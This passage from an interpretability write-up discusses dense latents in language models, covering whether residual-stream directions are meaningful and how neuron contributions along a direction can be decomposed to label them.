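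Readable neurons may also reveal little about the residual stream, where most of the dense latents discussed here are found. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream has much more need to compress information than MLP neurons do. If so, neurons could mostly represent single variables while the residual stream still mixed many.

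A more radical possibility is that single directions have no meaning of their own. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the holistic view that language models capture a word's meaning through its relations to other words. On this view, two spaces with different axes can represent the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both. SAE features seem to challenge this view because they suggest that meanings are built from a set of basic parts, but Grindrod argues that the view holds as long as the features are countable. If so, a dense latent could help to place words correctly without representing anything by itself.

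Neurons do offer a practical way to investigate the pair on the first principal component. Each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation $a_i$. The neurons' combined contribution along the pair's direction $d$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\,(w_i \cdot d)$$

Token embeddings and attention heads supply the rest. If a few neurons with clear functions account for most of the variation, we can use them to label the pair. If thousands of unrelated neurons each contribute a little, the pair is probably a by-product of adding them together, unless later layers use the sum.
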